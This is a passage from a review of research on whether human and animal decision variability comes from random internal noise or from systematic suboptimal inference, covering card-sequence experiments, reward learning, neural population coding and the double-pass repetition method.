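| Suboptimal choices, experiment 2 | 2% | 16% | 3% |

The model's thresholds for tilt were 2.6° and 2.2°, close to the directly measured 2.4°, even though the fit did not use the last-card trials. When Drugowitsch and colleagues simulated players with only one kind of noise, the same analysis correctly identified which kind it was.

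The 89% and 96% measure how much of the variability arises at the inference stage, not how much of it is random. The model treats every departure at that stage as noise, including departures that follow a fixed rule. Suppose a player ignores how far each card tilts and counts the cards on each side. If the cards are at +5°, +5° and −45°, he answers "pink" by two to one, while the ideal observer gets a total of −0.65 and answers "blue". He would make the same mistake every time he saw these cards. Across different sequences, however, the gap between his count and the correct total varies, and its variance grows with the number of cards, just as the variance of random inference noise does. Separating fixed errors from random noise required a third experiment, which repeated whole sequences.

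Some wrong beliefs would not add to the inference share. If a player misjudges how widely the decks scatter, the sign of the total stays the same, much as misjudging σ didn't change responses in the ellipse task. The fitted size of his inference noise would be wrong, because his choices depend only on the ratio of that noise to the evidence, but its growth with sequence length would still indicate the same stage.

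### When the input and the evidence are the same thing

In *Rats and humans can optimally accumulate evidence for decision-making*, Brunton, Botvinick and Brody (2013) had rats and people judge which of two streams contained more clicks. They attributed errors to noise in the sensory input rather than noise in the accumulator, the part of the decision process that keeps the running total.

Drugowitsch and colleagues object that this task cannot distinguish noisy hearing from noisy counting. If a click on the right counts as +1 and a click on the left as −1, the total is

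total = Σ (clickₜ + errorₜ)

The error could arise because the listener misheard the click or because he heard it perfectly but added it imprecisely, and both predict the same choices. An experimenter might be able to separate noise that comes with each click from noise that builds up during silence, but this would not show whether the noise of each click arises in hearing it or in adding it. In the card task, the tilt and the evidence it provides are different quantities linked by a curve, and the last-card trials measure perception of the tilt separately.

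The source of the clicks' noise remains open, because the objection doesn't show that the noise lies in the counting, and a result from tilted patterns may not apply to sounds. The balance between sensory noise and computational imperfections also depends on viewing conditions. According to Sanborn and colleagues, later work on visual search found computational imperfections of a similar size when viewing time was unlimited, but a larger share of sensory noise when it was short.

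### Gambles and rewards

When people choose between gambles described in numbers, sensory noise is close to zero, which leaves selection noise and noise in working out what the options are worth. Sanborn and colleagues discuss a case that separates these two. One gamble offers a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10, and the other offers a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. The first is better for anyone who prefers more money, however much they value each sum. If u is the value a person places on an amount, the difference is

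value of first − value of second = 0.05 × [u(£30) − u(£10)]

This difference is positive whenever £30 is worth more than £10. If only people's valuations fluctuate between choices, its size will change but its sign will not, so they should always choose the first gamble. If there is only selection noise, they should waver between the gambles as much as between any two options whose values differ by the same amount.

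In two studies of pairs in which one option was better in every respect, people were inconsistent on only 2.39% and 5.48% of choices. When choosing between gambles with similar expected values, they reverse their preference about a quarter of the time. Differences in how far apart the options are in value could explain part of this contrast, and people might also have a special routine for spotting an option that is better in every respect. Sanborn and colleagues consider fluctuating valuations the simpler explanation.

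In experiments on learning from rewards, people repeatedly choose between options whose values they have to discover. They often choose an option other than the one that seems best so far. Researchers usually interpret these choices as exploration, a deliberate attempt to learn more about the alternatives, and model them with the Boltzmann rule. But the estimates of value could themselves be noisy. A simple learning model with this property is

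new value = old value + α × (reward − old value) + noise

where α is the learning rate and the noise is larger when the reward is further from what the person expected. Suppose an option has an estimated value of 50 and pays 70. With α = 0.5, its new value should be 60. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the new value will fall below 58 about 34% of the time. A person who thinks that another option is worth 58 will then switch to it, without any wish to explore. She has chosen the option that she considers best, but to an observer who calculates the values without noise, she appears to be exploring.

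An error from selection noise affects only one choice, but an error from learning noise stays in the estimate and influences later choices until new rewards correct it. Sanborn and colleagues describe an experiment with options whose rewards drifted smoothly over time, in which the model that best matched people's behavior had noise in its learning updates. In fits of such models, learning noise accounts for most of the choices that seem exploratory. Brain activity after a reward and pupil dilation also predict how variable the learning steps are from trial to trial, which suggests that the noise is more than a convenient term in the equation.

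### Holding on to a belief despite noise

In *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures*, Weiss, Chambon and colleagues (2021) turned the card task and reward learning into two versions of the same game. Twenty-four people saw two to eight cards on each trial. In one version, they reported which deck the cards came from, and the deck occasionally changed between trials without warning. In the other, they tried to draw cards from a target deck by pressing one of two keys, and the correct key occasionally changed. The cards carried the same amount of information in both versions.

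People were right on about 82% of trials in each version, compared with 88% for the ideal observer. Inference noise was nearly the same in both, with a standard deviation of 0.51 when they watched and 0.55 when they acted, and people who were noisy in one version tended to be noisy in the other. Model comparison ruled out an additional Boltzmann rule at the choice stage in both versions.

The two versions did differ in how firmly people held on to their beliefs. Someone who is 90% sure of the current deck should be less sure at the start of the next trial, since the deck may have changed. If h is the probability of a change, the belief to carry over is

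next belief = (1 − h) × 0.9 + h × 0.1

The true h averaged 0.125, which gives 80%. People behaved as if h were 0.191 (75%) when they watched and 0.115 (81%) when they acted. They also needed more contradictory evidence to change their response when they acted, about 1.43 units of log-odds compared with 1.03 when they watched.

Noisy updates are less likely to overturn a firmer belief, so acting may protect people from some of the effects of their own noise. But acting also makes them slower to notice a real change. Weiss and colleagues varied the true rate of change between blocks of trials and found that people did better acting than watching when changes were rare, and worse when changes were frequent. Participants' performance thus reflected both inference noise and an assumption about the world that was sometimes wrong.

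### Possible causes of inference noise

Some ordinary explanations for noisy inference in the card task seem unlikely. Drugowitsch and colleagues point out that their model had a separate parameter for random lapses, that people's vision was as sharp as in other studies, and that accuracy neither rose with practice nor fell with fatigue. They conclude that people's inference was close to its maximum precision. But their experiments lasted at most two sessions of about an hour, and they leave open whether days or weeks of practice would make inference more precise.

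Noise could enter when the brain translates a card's tilt into evidence for a deck, when it represents that evidence, or when it updates the running total of evidence. The stored total might drift between cards, or cards arriving in quick succession might compete for limited processing capacity. If the cards came faster, choices should become less variable under the first explanation, because drift would have less time to build up, but more variable under the second, because competition would increase.

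Sampling is a third possible source of noise. If an observer represents a 66% belief in "pink" with ten random samples, the share of "pink" samples will typically be off by 15 percentage points. With a hundred samples, it will typically be off by five. Drawing fewer samples saves time or effort but makes the represented belief noisier.

An observer who combined the cards perfectly and drew a sample only when choosing would show selection noise, which accounted for 3% to 6% of the variability in the card experiments. If sampling is the main cause of the variability, it must therefore happen while the evidence accumulates, so that errors in the belief after one card carry over to the next.

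Sanborn and colleagues favor a kind of sampling in which each new hypothesis is usually close to the previous one, with occasional large jumps. This should make successive errors resemble each other and produce more extreme errors than a bell curve allows. They report both patterns in people's judgments, and independent, bell-shaped noise would produce neither. The card data can't test the prediction about extreme errors well, because choices between two options reveal little about the shape of the noise. The card analysis assumed a bell curve, but this doesn't seem to have led to the wrong conclusion about the stage at which noise enters. When Drugowitsch and colleagues simulated noise with many extreme errors, the analysis still identified where it came from.

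### Whether the noise is useful

Noise might do little harm in a changing world. As the world changes, old evidence becomes less relevant, so an observer should become less certain over time, and random disturbances of a belief can have a similar effect. Sanborn and colleagues also argue that randomness helps the mind move between hypotheses instead of getting stuck on one, and they cite work in which learning noise was adaptive when rewards were volatile.

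Findling and Wyart (2024), in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, found that moderate computation noise helped artificial neural networks cope with uncertain conditions that their training had not prepared them for. Noise can therefore be useful to a learning system, but human inference noise may have other origins.

In the experiment in *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, people's choices became more variable but their learning became more precise when rewards were more volatile. Because people's learning noise fell when conditions changed, it cannot be entirely a fixed limit of the brain. The result also counts against the idea that people increase this noise to adapt, although a constant amount of it could still help in volatile conditions.

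Noise may explain some systematic errors. People in the card task gave too much weight to the most recent cards, and Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest that this could be a sensible response to imprecise inference, because older evidence has passed through more noisy processing. Whether it is sensible depends on where the noise enters. If people remember each card separately and the memories decay, older cards deserve less weight. But if the noise enters a running total, as in the model that fitted best, discounting the total shrinks old evidence and old noise in the same proportion, so nearly equal weights are still best.

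## How noise and wrong inference show up in populations of neurons

The card experiments place most of the variability at the inference stage, but choices alone can't show what neurons do at that stage. When a stimulus repeats, the variance of a single cortical neuron's spike count is roughly as large as its mean, so a neuron that averages ten spikes typically fires about three more or three fewer. Behavior, however, can draw on thousands of neurons. If 10,000 of them carried the same signal with independent noise, the noise in their average would be a hundred times smaller than in any one of them.

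This makes the variability of behavior puzzling. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, recall classic recordings from MT, a motion area of the monkey brain, where single neurons were highly informative about how finely the monkey could tell directions apart. An animal seems to gain surprisingly little from having thousands of such neurons. The neurons might share noise that averaging can't remove, the brain might make poor use of them, or both.

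### A network that combines sight and sound

Beck and colleagues simulated a network that locates an object by sight and sound. Two populations of input neurons, one for each sense, encode the object's position and connect to a population of output neurons. Each output neuron adds up its inputs using fixed connection weights, converts the sum into a probability of firing, and fires at random with that probability. This randomness is the network's internal noise. The network's "behavior" is the best estimate of position that can be decoded from the output spikes.

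They compared the variance of this estimate with the lowest variance that the information in the input populations permits. With the right weights, a small network's variance was above this bound, but the gap almost vanished as they added output neurons. When they made the network rely too heavily on the less reliable sense, its variance stayed well above the bound however many neurons they added.

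For example, suppose that sight alone locates the object with a variance of 1 squared degree and sound alone with a variance of 4. The best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, 0.8 for sight and 0.2 for sound, and give a combined variance of 0.8. Equal weights give 1.25. Suppose also that random firing in N output neurons adds 20/N to the variance.

| Output neurons | Variance, right weights | Variance, equal weights | Share of the equal-weights excess due to the weights |
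|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.80 | 2.25 | 31% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 1.27 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 99.6% |

This result leads Beck and colleagues to question the common explanation that performance improves because single neurons become less noisy. Researchers often check whether the Fano factor, the variance of a neuron's spike count divided by its mean, falls when an animal pays attention or learns a task. If single-neuron noise averages out, a lower Fano factor can't explain much of the improvement, but better connection weights could.

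The simulation doesn't show that internal noise is unimportant in general. Each output neuron has its own independent noise, so averaging across neurons necessarily reduces it. The bound also takes the activity of the input populations as given, so any noise that the eye or ear adds before that stage raises the bound and isn't counted as internal.

### How much a population can convey

To deal with noise that neurons share, one needs a measure of what a whole population conveys about a stimulus. The usual one is linear Fisher information:

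I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′

Here f is the list of the neurons' average responses, and f′ is how much each average changes per degree of change in the stimulus. The covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each neuron and the covariance of each pair. If a decoder estimates the stimulus from the best weighted sum of the responses, its estimate has a variance of 1/I, so information of 4 means a standard deviation of half a degree.

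When the noise is independent, each neuron adds its squared slope divided by its variance to the total information, so twice as many similar neurons carry twice as much information. Correlated noise can lower or raise this total. Take two neurons, each with a variance of 1, whose responses both rise by one unit per degree. With independent noise, their total information is 2. If their noise has a correlation of 0.5, the information drops to 1.33, because adding the responses also adds the shared noise. But if one neuron's response rises and the other's falls, the same correlation increases the information to 4, because the decoder now subtracts one response from the other, which cancels much of the shared noise.

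Even a neuron that doesn't respond to the stimulus can add information. Pairing it with a neuron of slope 1, with the same correlation of 0.5, raises the information from 1 to 1.33, because its activity reveals part of the other neuron's noise.

### Correlations that no decoder can remove

Shared noise is a serious problem only when it imitates a change in the stimulus. Suppose that on one trial, every neuron responds to a grating at 45° exactly as it would to a grating at 45.1°. No decoder can correct this error, because the activity is what the other grating would have produced. If these false shifts have a variance of ε across trials, they add ε f′f′ᵀ to the covariance matrix, and the information becomes

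I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

where I₀ is the information without the shifts. The formula is easier to read upside down, as 1/I = 1/I₀ + ε. The variance of the best estimate has one part that shrinks as the population grows and another that doesn't. With ε = 0.01, an I₀ of 10,000 gives 99.0, and doubling I₀ to 20,000 gives only 99.5. The ceiling is 1/ε, or 100.

Theorists call these correlations information-limiting or differential correlations, and they can be tiny. Suppose that each neuron has a mean of ten spikes, a variance of ten, and a slope of plus or minus one spike per degree. Each neuron contributes 0.1 to the information, so 1,000 neurons give an I₀ of 100. An ε of 0.01 creates a correlation of only about 0.001 between two neurons with the same slope, but it halves the information in this population. An experimenter would struggle to detect such a correlation in a pair of neurons, especially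 among larger correlations that don't limit information.

Each variance in the table is the sum of 20/N, which shrinks as N grows, and a constant, which is 0.8 with the right weights and 1.25 with equal weights. In recordings from the output neurons alone, the wrong weights appear as stronger information-limiting correlations. Alexandre Pouget, one of Beck's coauthors, reached the same conclusion in a later talk.

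### One pattern with several possible causes

Noise in the sense organs can produce the same pattern as wrong weights, because every cortical neuron that depends on the same receptors inherits the same error. Kanitscheider, Coen Cagli and Pouget (2015), in *Origin of information-limiting noise correlations*, concluded that noise at the sensory periphery could have a major effect on cortical activity in widely studied discrimination tasks. *Information Geometry of the Retinal Representation Manifold* supports this idea with a model of the retina. The model's responses varied most in a direction close to the one that best distinguished stimuli. Removing the correlations improved discrimination at every population size tested.

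The stimulus can also cause the shared variation. Two displays of moving dots can have the same overall direction but different individual dots. Klam, Zemel and Pouget studied the correlations that such differences cause in motion filters, which are simple models of motion-sensitive neurons. They included no internal noise. An experimenter who averages over different dot patterns could mistake this external noise for noise in the brain.

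Feedback is another cause of correlated variability. *The implications of perception as probabilistic inference for correlated neural variability* (Haefner, Berkes and Fiser, 2018) models activity in the primary visual cortex (V1) as representing the brain's belief about the image, and this belief depends partly on what the brain expects. Suppose someone has to decide whether a noisy image contains a vertical or a horizontal grating. If she starts to believe it is vertical, feedback makes the neurons that favor "vertical" more active and those that favor "horizontal" less active, even if the image contains no grating. Her belief differs from trial to trial, so neurons that favor the same answer fluctuate together. These fluctuations lie along the direction in neural activity that distinguishes the two answers, but they carry information about her belief.

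The model represents a one-second trial with 80 random samples, so it combines feedback with sampling noise. It predicts that the pattern of correlations changes with the task. A choice between two diagonal gratings should strengthen the correlations among neurons that prefer those diagonals, and a task with three possible answers should produce three peaks in the pattern. Haefner and colleagues compared the two-choice prediction with recordings from MT during a motion task. As predicted, neurons supporting the same answer were more strongly correlated than neurons supporting opposite answers, but the model didn't match the data for neurons with very different preferences.

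A fixed source of noise in the eye would not explain why correlations depend on the task. But the feedback model still requires a wrong internal model, because it fit the recordings reasonably well only with considerable uncertainty about which directions were relevant, even though the monkeys received a cue on each trial. Feedback can also make inference worse. When the evidence is weak, an early belief changes the sensory activity, which then appears to confirm the belief, so early evidence has too much influence.

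Measuring ε in one population therefore doesn't show whether noise or wrong inference caused it. Comparing the information in the population with the information in its inputs would help, since any loss must occur between them. In a large population, independent firing noise could not explain much of that loss, but shared noise still could.

### Whether information levels off in mouse visual cortex

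If information-limiting correlations are strong, the information in a population should level off as the number of neurons grows. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, looked for this effect in V1 of four awake mice. The mice passively watched faint gratings drift in one of eight directions. In each of 16 sessions, the researchers recorded between 273 and 386 neurons at once and calculated how well a linear decoder could tell two directions apart.

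Each added neuron contributed less information than the one before. To find out why, they shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, so that one neuron's response on trial 5 might be paired with another's on trial 12 with the same grating. This preserved each neuron's average response and variability but removed the correlations between neurons. After shuffling, information increased in proportion to the number of neurons, so the correlations must have caused the diminishing returns.

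Kafashan and colleagues then fitted the formula above, with I₀ proportional to the number of neurons, and extrapolated. They estimated that tens of thousands of neurons would carry 95% of the information about direction. That is a small part of V1, which has hundreds of thousands of neurons. This estimate depended only weakly on the contrast of the gratings.

Moosavi and colleagues reached a different conclusion from larger recordings that Stringer and colleagues made in the same area. The recordings covered 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice, which watched gratings with orientations between 43° and 47°, with about 1,000 trials per degree. The question was how well the neurons could distinguish orientations up to 45° from those above it.

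Their method divides the noise into components, each of which is a pattern in which the neurons fluctuate together. A component contributes

(signal strength × alignment with the signal) / noise strength

to the total information. Signal strength grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The strongest noise components grow just as fast, so each of them adds a fixed amount of information at most. Weaker components grow more slowly, which means that the signal increasingly stands out from them. Information can then keep growing, provided that enough of the signal lies along those weaker components.

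In the recordings, alignment followed a power law: it was proportional to noise strength raised to an exponent γ. At γ = 1, information grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and at γ = 2 it has a ceiling. The transition depends on a second exponent, α, which describes how the noise strengths change with population size:

critical γ = (2 + α) / (1 + α)

For one mouse, α was 0.164, which gives a critical value of 1.86. The measured γ was 1.42, so information should grow without limit, roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.52. Ten times as many neurons would carry about 3.3 times as much information. After a correction for the limited number of trials, γ was below the critical value in all five mice, averaging 1.26 compared with a critical value of 1.91.

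This growth can't continue forever, because the cortex can't contain more information about a grating than the eyes send. Moosavi and colleagues acknowledge that the retina and the finite number of neurons still set limits. Their result means that any ceiling is too high, or the correlations behind it too weak, to show up in how information grows with population size in these recordings. They attribute the disagreement with earlier work to overly simple assumptions about how noise grows with population size. Kafashan and colleagues compared several assumptions and found that the one they used fitted best, but over a few hundred neurons, a curve that is about to level off looks much like one that keeps rising more and more slowly. The stimuli also differed between the studies. Other work favors a ceiling, including *Strong information-limiting correlations in early visual areas* by Montijn,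 Liu and colleagues.

The extrapolation matters a great deal for explaining behavior. In one session of the 2021 experiment, an observer could have used the recorded neurons to distinguish directions about 15° apart with 80% accuracy. If 20,000 neurons carried 95% of the information, all of V1 would have about four times as much as 329 neurons, and this threshold would fall to about 7°. If information instead grew at the rate found in the 2026 analysis, 300,000 neurons would have about 34 times as much, and the threshold would be below 3°. Earlier behavioral studies of mice found thresholds from 6.6° to 40°, although they used other stimuli.

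If the first figure is right, the best mice use most of the information in V1, so the main loss occurs in V1 or before it. If the second is right, even the best mice waste most of that information, and the main loss occurs later. A late loss could come from noise, in the form of shared fluctuations in the areas that receive signals from V1. It could also come from wrong inference, either because a decoder has the wrong weights or because the animal holds a mistaken belief, like the rats who kept relearning a fixed rule. An early loss could likewise come from noise or poor processing, in V1 or before it.

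The recordings also qualify the claim that single-neuron noise is unimportant. V1 carried more information about direction when mice ran faster, which researchers sometimes treat as a sign of greater attention. Kafashan and colleagues traced the improvement to a combination of changes in average responses, single-neuron variability and correlations. Independent noise does not average out completely across a few hundred neurons, so single-neuron noise could affect behavior if a later brain area receives input from only that many at a time.

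### Eye movements and reaching

Recordings from a sensory area can't show how much variability movement adds. Smooth pursuit, in which the eyes follow a moving target, is a useful comparison because its sensory and motor sides are both fairly well understood. Beck and colleagues discuss a 2005 study by Osborne, Lisberger and Bialek, who attributed 92% of the variability in monkeys' pursuit to errors in sensory estimates of the target's speed, direction and timing. The motor circuits seem to follow these estimates closely, including their errors.

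If internal noise explains the variability in behavior, there must be a lot of it in or before MT and very little after. Beck and colleagues find this strange, since the neurons in both places are similar. They suggest instead that the sensory computation is harder than the motor one. In their view, the sensory stage is a severe approximation because MT neurons are probably tuned to motion in natural scenes and so handle a single dot poorly, while the motor stage is nearly exact because the eyeball rotates in only three ways.

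However, noise could explain the asymmetry even if individual sensory neurons are no noisier than motor neurons. Errors that start in the retina are shared by all the neurons downstream, so averaging doesn't remove them, while independent noise in many motor neurons largely cancels out.

There is also evidence that motion-sensitive neurons adapt well to their input. In *Efficient sensory cortical coding optimizes pursuit eye movements*, Liu, Macellaio and Osborne (2016) changed how much a target's motion varied. Within 100 milliseconds, the neurons and the eye movements adjusted their sensitivity to the new range in a way that maximized information about motion and minimized tracking errors. This makes a crude mismatch between the neurons and the task less likely, but neurons with the right sensitivity could still have the wrong filter.

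An arm is much harder to model than an eyeball, so Beck and colleagues predict that much of the variability in reaching comes from planning, when the brain has to approximate how the arm will behave, and less comes from the muscles. They cite a 2006 study of movement variability by Churchland, Afshar and Shenoy as consistent with this.

Variability that begins during planning could come from either internal noise or wrong inference. Random fluctuations in the planning circuits would make plans vary. A crude model of the arm could also make repeated reaches vary, by amplifying small differences in the arm's sensed position or by changing through learning. Testing whether the plan still varies when the sensed position stays the same would be more informative.

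### How well the brain reads its own neurons

The brain might weight the neurons in a sensory area badly even if they carry plenty of information. Researchers can look for signs of this in choice correlations, which measure how closely a neuron's fluctuations match the animal's choices when the stimulus stays the same. If the brain ignored a neuron and that neuron shared no noise with others, its choice correlation would be zero.

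Information-limiting correlations complicate the picture. Suppose that a false shift with standard deviation σ_b affects all the neurons, and that the animal's estimate contains this shift and no other error. A single neuron contains the same shift plus noise of its own, so an estimate from that neuron alone has a larger standard deviation, σ_n. The correlation between the two estimates is then

choice correlation = σ_b / σ_n

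If the animal's threshold is 2° and the neuron's is 8°, the choice correlation is 0.25. This holds even if the brain gives that neuron no weight, because the shift reaches the decision through the other neurons.

*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* applied this reasoning to two areas of the monkey brain, MSTd and VIP, which respond to the animal's own movement. In both areas, choice correlations were proportional to the ratio of behavioral to neuronal thresholds, as information-limiting correlations require, but the factor of proportionality differed between the areas. By combining these factors with the monkeys' thresholds after each area was inactivated, the researchers inferred how strong the limiting correlations were and how much weight each area received. Their model correctly predicted that inactivating VIP would not significantly change the monkeys'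 thresholds.

The proportional pattern means that the neurons share a fluctuation with the monkey's decision. The same pattern would appear whether the fluctuation began as sensory noise that good weights could not have removed at this stage, or an earlier area amplified it by using the wrong weights. A monkey can therefore read MSTd almost perfectly even if most of the variability in its behavior comes from bad inference further upstream. Inactivation reveals more about weights than choice correlations do, because an area can share fluctuations with a decision without contributing much to it.

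*Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* describes two neurons in area V4 of the monkey visual cortex whose firing fell at the same depths, so both were sensitive to the same small changes. Adding their signals could improve the judgment of depth. The size of the improvement depends on whether their noise moves in the same direction as the signal, regardless of where that noise comes from.

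### Moving dots against moving gratings

Changing the stimulus could distinguish wrong inference from internal noise better than recording from one area at a time. Beck and colleagues proposed comparing moving dots with equally informative striped patches in speed perception, and a similar comparison is possible for smooth pursuit. Sensory errors should account for less of the variance when the target is better suited to MT if wrong inference causes most of them, but their share should hardly change if they come mainly from internal noise.

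The share is an insensitive measure, though. If sensory errors account for 92% of the variance and a better stimulus halves their contribution, their share drops only to 85%, while the total variance falls by 46%. It is better to compare the sensory variance itself.

It is also hard to match the two stimuli. They carry equal information only if an ideal observer who sees the images, including any random differences between dot patterns, would perform equally well on both. Otherwise, external noise in the dots would be mistaken for poor processing. Even with a good match, internal noise might affect the two stimuli differently. Suppose that a striped patch makes a neuron respond four times as strongly as dots do, so that its mean rises from 10 spikes to 40 and its slope from 1 to 4. If its variance equals its mean, its information rises from 0.1 to 0.4, even though the weights and the neuron's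 noisiness at a given firing rate stay the same. This would matter little in a population so large that independent noise averages out, but it could matter a lot if behavior depends on a few neurons.

In a related pursuit experiment, Egger and Lisberger's *Neural structure of a sensory decoder for motor control* found that changing the size of the target also changed the relationship between the mean and the variance of the eye movements. This contradicts a simple model in which noise depends only on the size of the signal. They explain it with a circuit that has several parallel pathways and sources of variation. Since a larger target can also provide more information about its motion, the experiment isn't the matched comparison that Beck and colleagues had in mind. Even so, it means we can't assume that a single noise parameter estimated with one target describes the same monkey's responses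 to another.

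## Showing people the same stimulus twice to separate the two causes

Showing people exactly the same stimulus twice avoids relying on how well the experimenter has matched two different stimuli. Only deterministic deviations from optimal inference recur when the stimulus is repeated, so how consistently a person chooses indicates how much of their variability is random. Researchers who study perception call this the double-pass method, which goes back to Green (1964) and Burgess and Colborne (1988).

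### From agreement to a share of variance

Suppose that someone looks at a display that favors neither answer and says "right" whenever an internal quantity is above zero. This quantity is D + R₁ on the first showing and D + R₂ on the second. D is the deterministic deviation, which differs between displays but stays the same when a display repeats. R₁ and R₂ are random, independent of each other and equally variable. If all three follow bell curves with mean zero, the deterministic share of the variance is

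ρ = variance of D / (variance of D + variance of R)

This share is also the correlation between the two showings, because D is all they have in common.

To get from ρ to the rate of agreement, scale both quantities to a variance of one and call them X and Y. Then Y equals ρX + √(1 − ρ²)Z, where Z is another random quantity that is independent of X. If X and Z are the coordinates of a point, these points scatter evenly in all directions around the origin. One line through the origin separates the points where the first answer is "right" from those where it is "left". A second line does the same for the second answer, and the angle between the two lines is the one whose cosine is ρ. The answers differ only if the point falls in one of the two wedges between the lines. The wedges cover a share arccos(ρ)/π of all directions, so

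agreement = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

If a third of the variance is deterministic, the angle is 70.5° and the two answers agree 61% of the time, only 11 percentage points more than if the person tossed a coin for each answer.

Most displays favor one answer, so people give the same answer both times more often, whatever the value of ρ. The right-hand column of the table shows how often they do so when the evidence favors one answer by one standard deviation of D + R, which leads them to give that answer 84% of the time.

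| Deterministic share (ρ) | Agreement with balanced evidence | Agreement when the evidence favors one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 1/3 | 61% | 78% |
| 1/2 | 67% | 81% |
| 2/3 | 73% | 84% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

An agreement rate alone is therefore not enough to tell how much of someone's deviation is random. A rate of 73% could come from someone with mostly deterministic deviations who saw balanced displays, or from someone with entirely random deviations who saw easier ones.

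### Faint targets among random specks

In vision research, the repeated stimuli are often faint targets hidden in random specks. For *Object segmentation controls image reconstruction from natural scenes*, observers completed blocks of 100 trials in which the last 50 repeated the first 50 in a new order. The specks are external noise. Because they are the same on both showings, their effect on the observer belongs to D, while internal noise makes up R. Researchers usually report the ratio of the two standard deviations, as in *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*. If internal noise has k times the standard deviation of the effect of the specks, then

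ρ = 1 / (1 + k²)

*Internal noise measures in coarse and fine motion direction discrimination tasks* explains that accuracy and agreement together determine k. The right-hand column of the table applies to an observer who gets 84% of the trials right. If she gives the same answer both times on 81% of repeats, ρ is one half and her internal noise is as large as the effect of the specks. If she does so on 78%, her internal noise is 1.4 times as large as that effect.

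The specks in these experiments sometimes look like the target and would mislead an ideal observer too. D therefore combines errors that nobody could avoid with errors that come from a poor filter, so ρ is not the deterministic share of an observer's shortfall from the best possible performance. Separating the two kinds of error requires subtracting the evidence that an ideal observer would get from the same display.

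The estimates also need a lot of data. With 50 pairs, the standard error of an agreement rate near 80% is almost six percentage points, and reducing it to one point takes 1,600 pairs. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* puts the precision of the method at 10% to 20%, depending on the number of trials and observers. Showing each stimulus more than twice should not change the estimate on average, and studies that did so have found internal noise in the same range.

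A preference for one answer raises agreement between repeats too. Someone who says "yes" at random on 80% of trials will give the same answer on 68% of repeats (0.8² + 0.2²). The original procedure assumed unbiased observers, and researchers have since adapted it. The model in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* uses the share of trials on which people choose the first of two sounds to estimate their bias and internal noise together. *Forgetting in visual working memory* uses a version of the method for confidence ratings.

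Repeats can also help explain why people improve with practice. Consider again the observer who is right on 84% of trials and agrees with herself on 81% of repeats. Suppose she trains until she is right on 90% of trials. If training halved her internal noise, her agreement should rise to 91%. If it made her respond more strongly to the target and left the ratio of internal to external noise unchanged, her agreement should rise only to 86%. Accuracy alone could not distinguish the two explanations.

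Agreement also limits how well any model can predict a person's choices from the stimulus. If someone gives her more common answer to each display with probability q, she agrees with herself on a share q² + (1 − q)² of repeats, and no model can be right more often than q. Solving for q gives the upper limit in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*:

highest possible accuracy of a model = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

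If the observer is equally consistent on every display, 78% agreement means that the best possible model would predict 87% of her choices. If she is instead perfectly consistent on some displays and guesses on the others, the best model would predict only 78%. The true limit lies between these two figures, so a model that predicts 80% of her choices could already be as good as possible or could be missing a good deal of structure.

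### Repeating whole card sequences

Drugowitsch and colleagues applied this idea to their card game in a third experiment, to find out how much of the variability at the inference stage was random. They recruited 20 new people and analyzed data from the 18 who completed both sessions. Each sequence had 4, 8 or 12 cards and appeared again unchanged, usually 3 to 12 minutes after the first showing. Nobody reported noticing any repeats.

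Their analysis starts from the earlier model of noisy inference and divides the error on each card into two parts:

perceived evidence = correct evidence + b(tilt) + ε

Here b is a fixed function of the card's tilt, and ε is new random noise on each showing. Because the correct evidence is a separate term, ρ now measures the share of the deviation from the ideal observer that repeats, which the vision experiments could not measure. The analysis estimates only the variance of b and requires no assumption about its shape. It can therefore detect biases that nobody has thought of, including ones that depend on the whole sequence, as long as they stay the same between showings.

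Deterministic deviations made up 33% of the shortfall with two decks and 37% with three. People repeated their choices more often than a model with only random noise predicts, but they also gave many inconsistent answers. On a two-deck sequence with evenly balanced evidence, a 33% share corresponds to the 61% agreement in the table.

The remaining 67% and 63% include sensory and selection noise, but these together caused less than a tenth of the total shortfall, so most of the remainder is random variation in the inference itself. A single card in the two-deck game provides only 0.085 bits of information about the deck (one bit would be enough to identify it), and people lost about 29% of that to the random part alone.

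Binary choices contain little information about variances, so such an analysis might not recover the right share of deterministic deviation. Drugowitsch and colleagues tested it on simulated players who had known shares and saw the same sequences as the participants. On average, the estimates were accurate for shares in the range they had found in people.

The split was also similar in the two versions of the game, although people fell further short of the ideal observer with three decks. The harder task seems to have increased both kinds of error in about the same proportion. Beck and colleagues expect suboptimal inference to matter more as tasks become more complex. If so, repeatable errors might make up a larger share of the total with three decks. The experiment showed no clear sign of this, but adding a third deck makes the task only slightly more complex.

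### Shuffled and mirrored sequences

An exact repeat can show that a bias exists but not what it is. Participants therefore also saw each sequence in three altered forms: with its cards in a different order, with their tilts mirrored, and with both changes. Mirroring reflects each tilt around the center of the deck that produced it. For example, a card at +60° from the deck centered on +45° becomes a card at +30°. Both cards provide the same evidence, because sin(120°) equals sin(60°).

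The ideal observer and a person whose only flaw is random noise are both as consistent across these reordered versions as across exact copies. If agreement drops when the order changes, the person must have a bias that depends on order.

Suppose that four cards provide evidence of +0.8, +0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, where positive numbers favor pink. The total is +0.1, so the best answer is "pink". A player with a recency bias multiplies his running total by 0.8 before he adds each new card. His final total is −0.27, so he answers "blue", and he gives the same answer when the sequence is repeated. If the cards come back in reverse order, his total is +0.43, and he answers "pink".

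In the experiment, agreement fell with both shuffling and mirroring, but more clearly with shuffling. Drugowitsch and colleagues estimated how much each card influenced people's choices and found a recency bias. Cards close to vertical or horizontal also had more influence than they should have.

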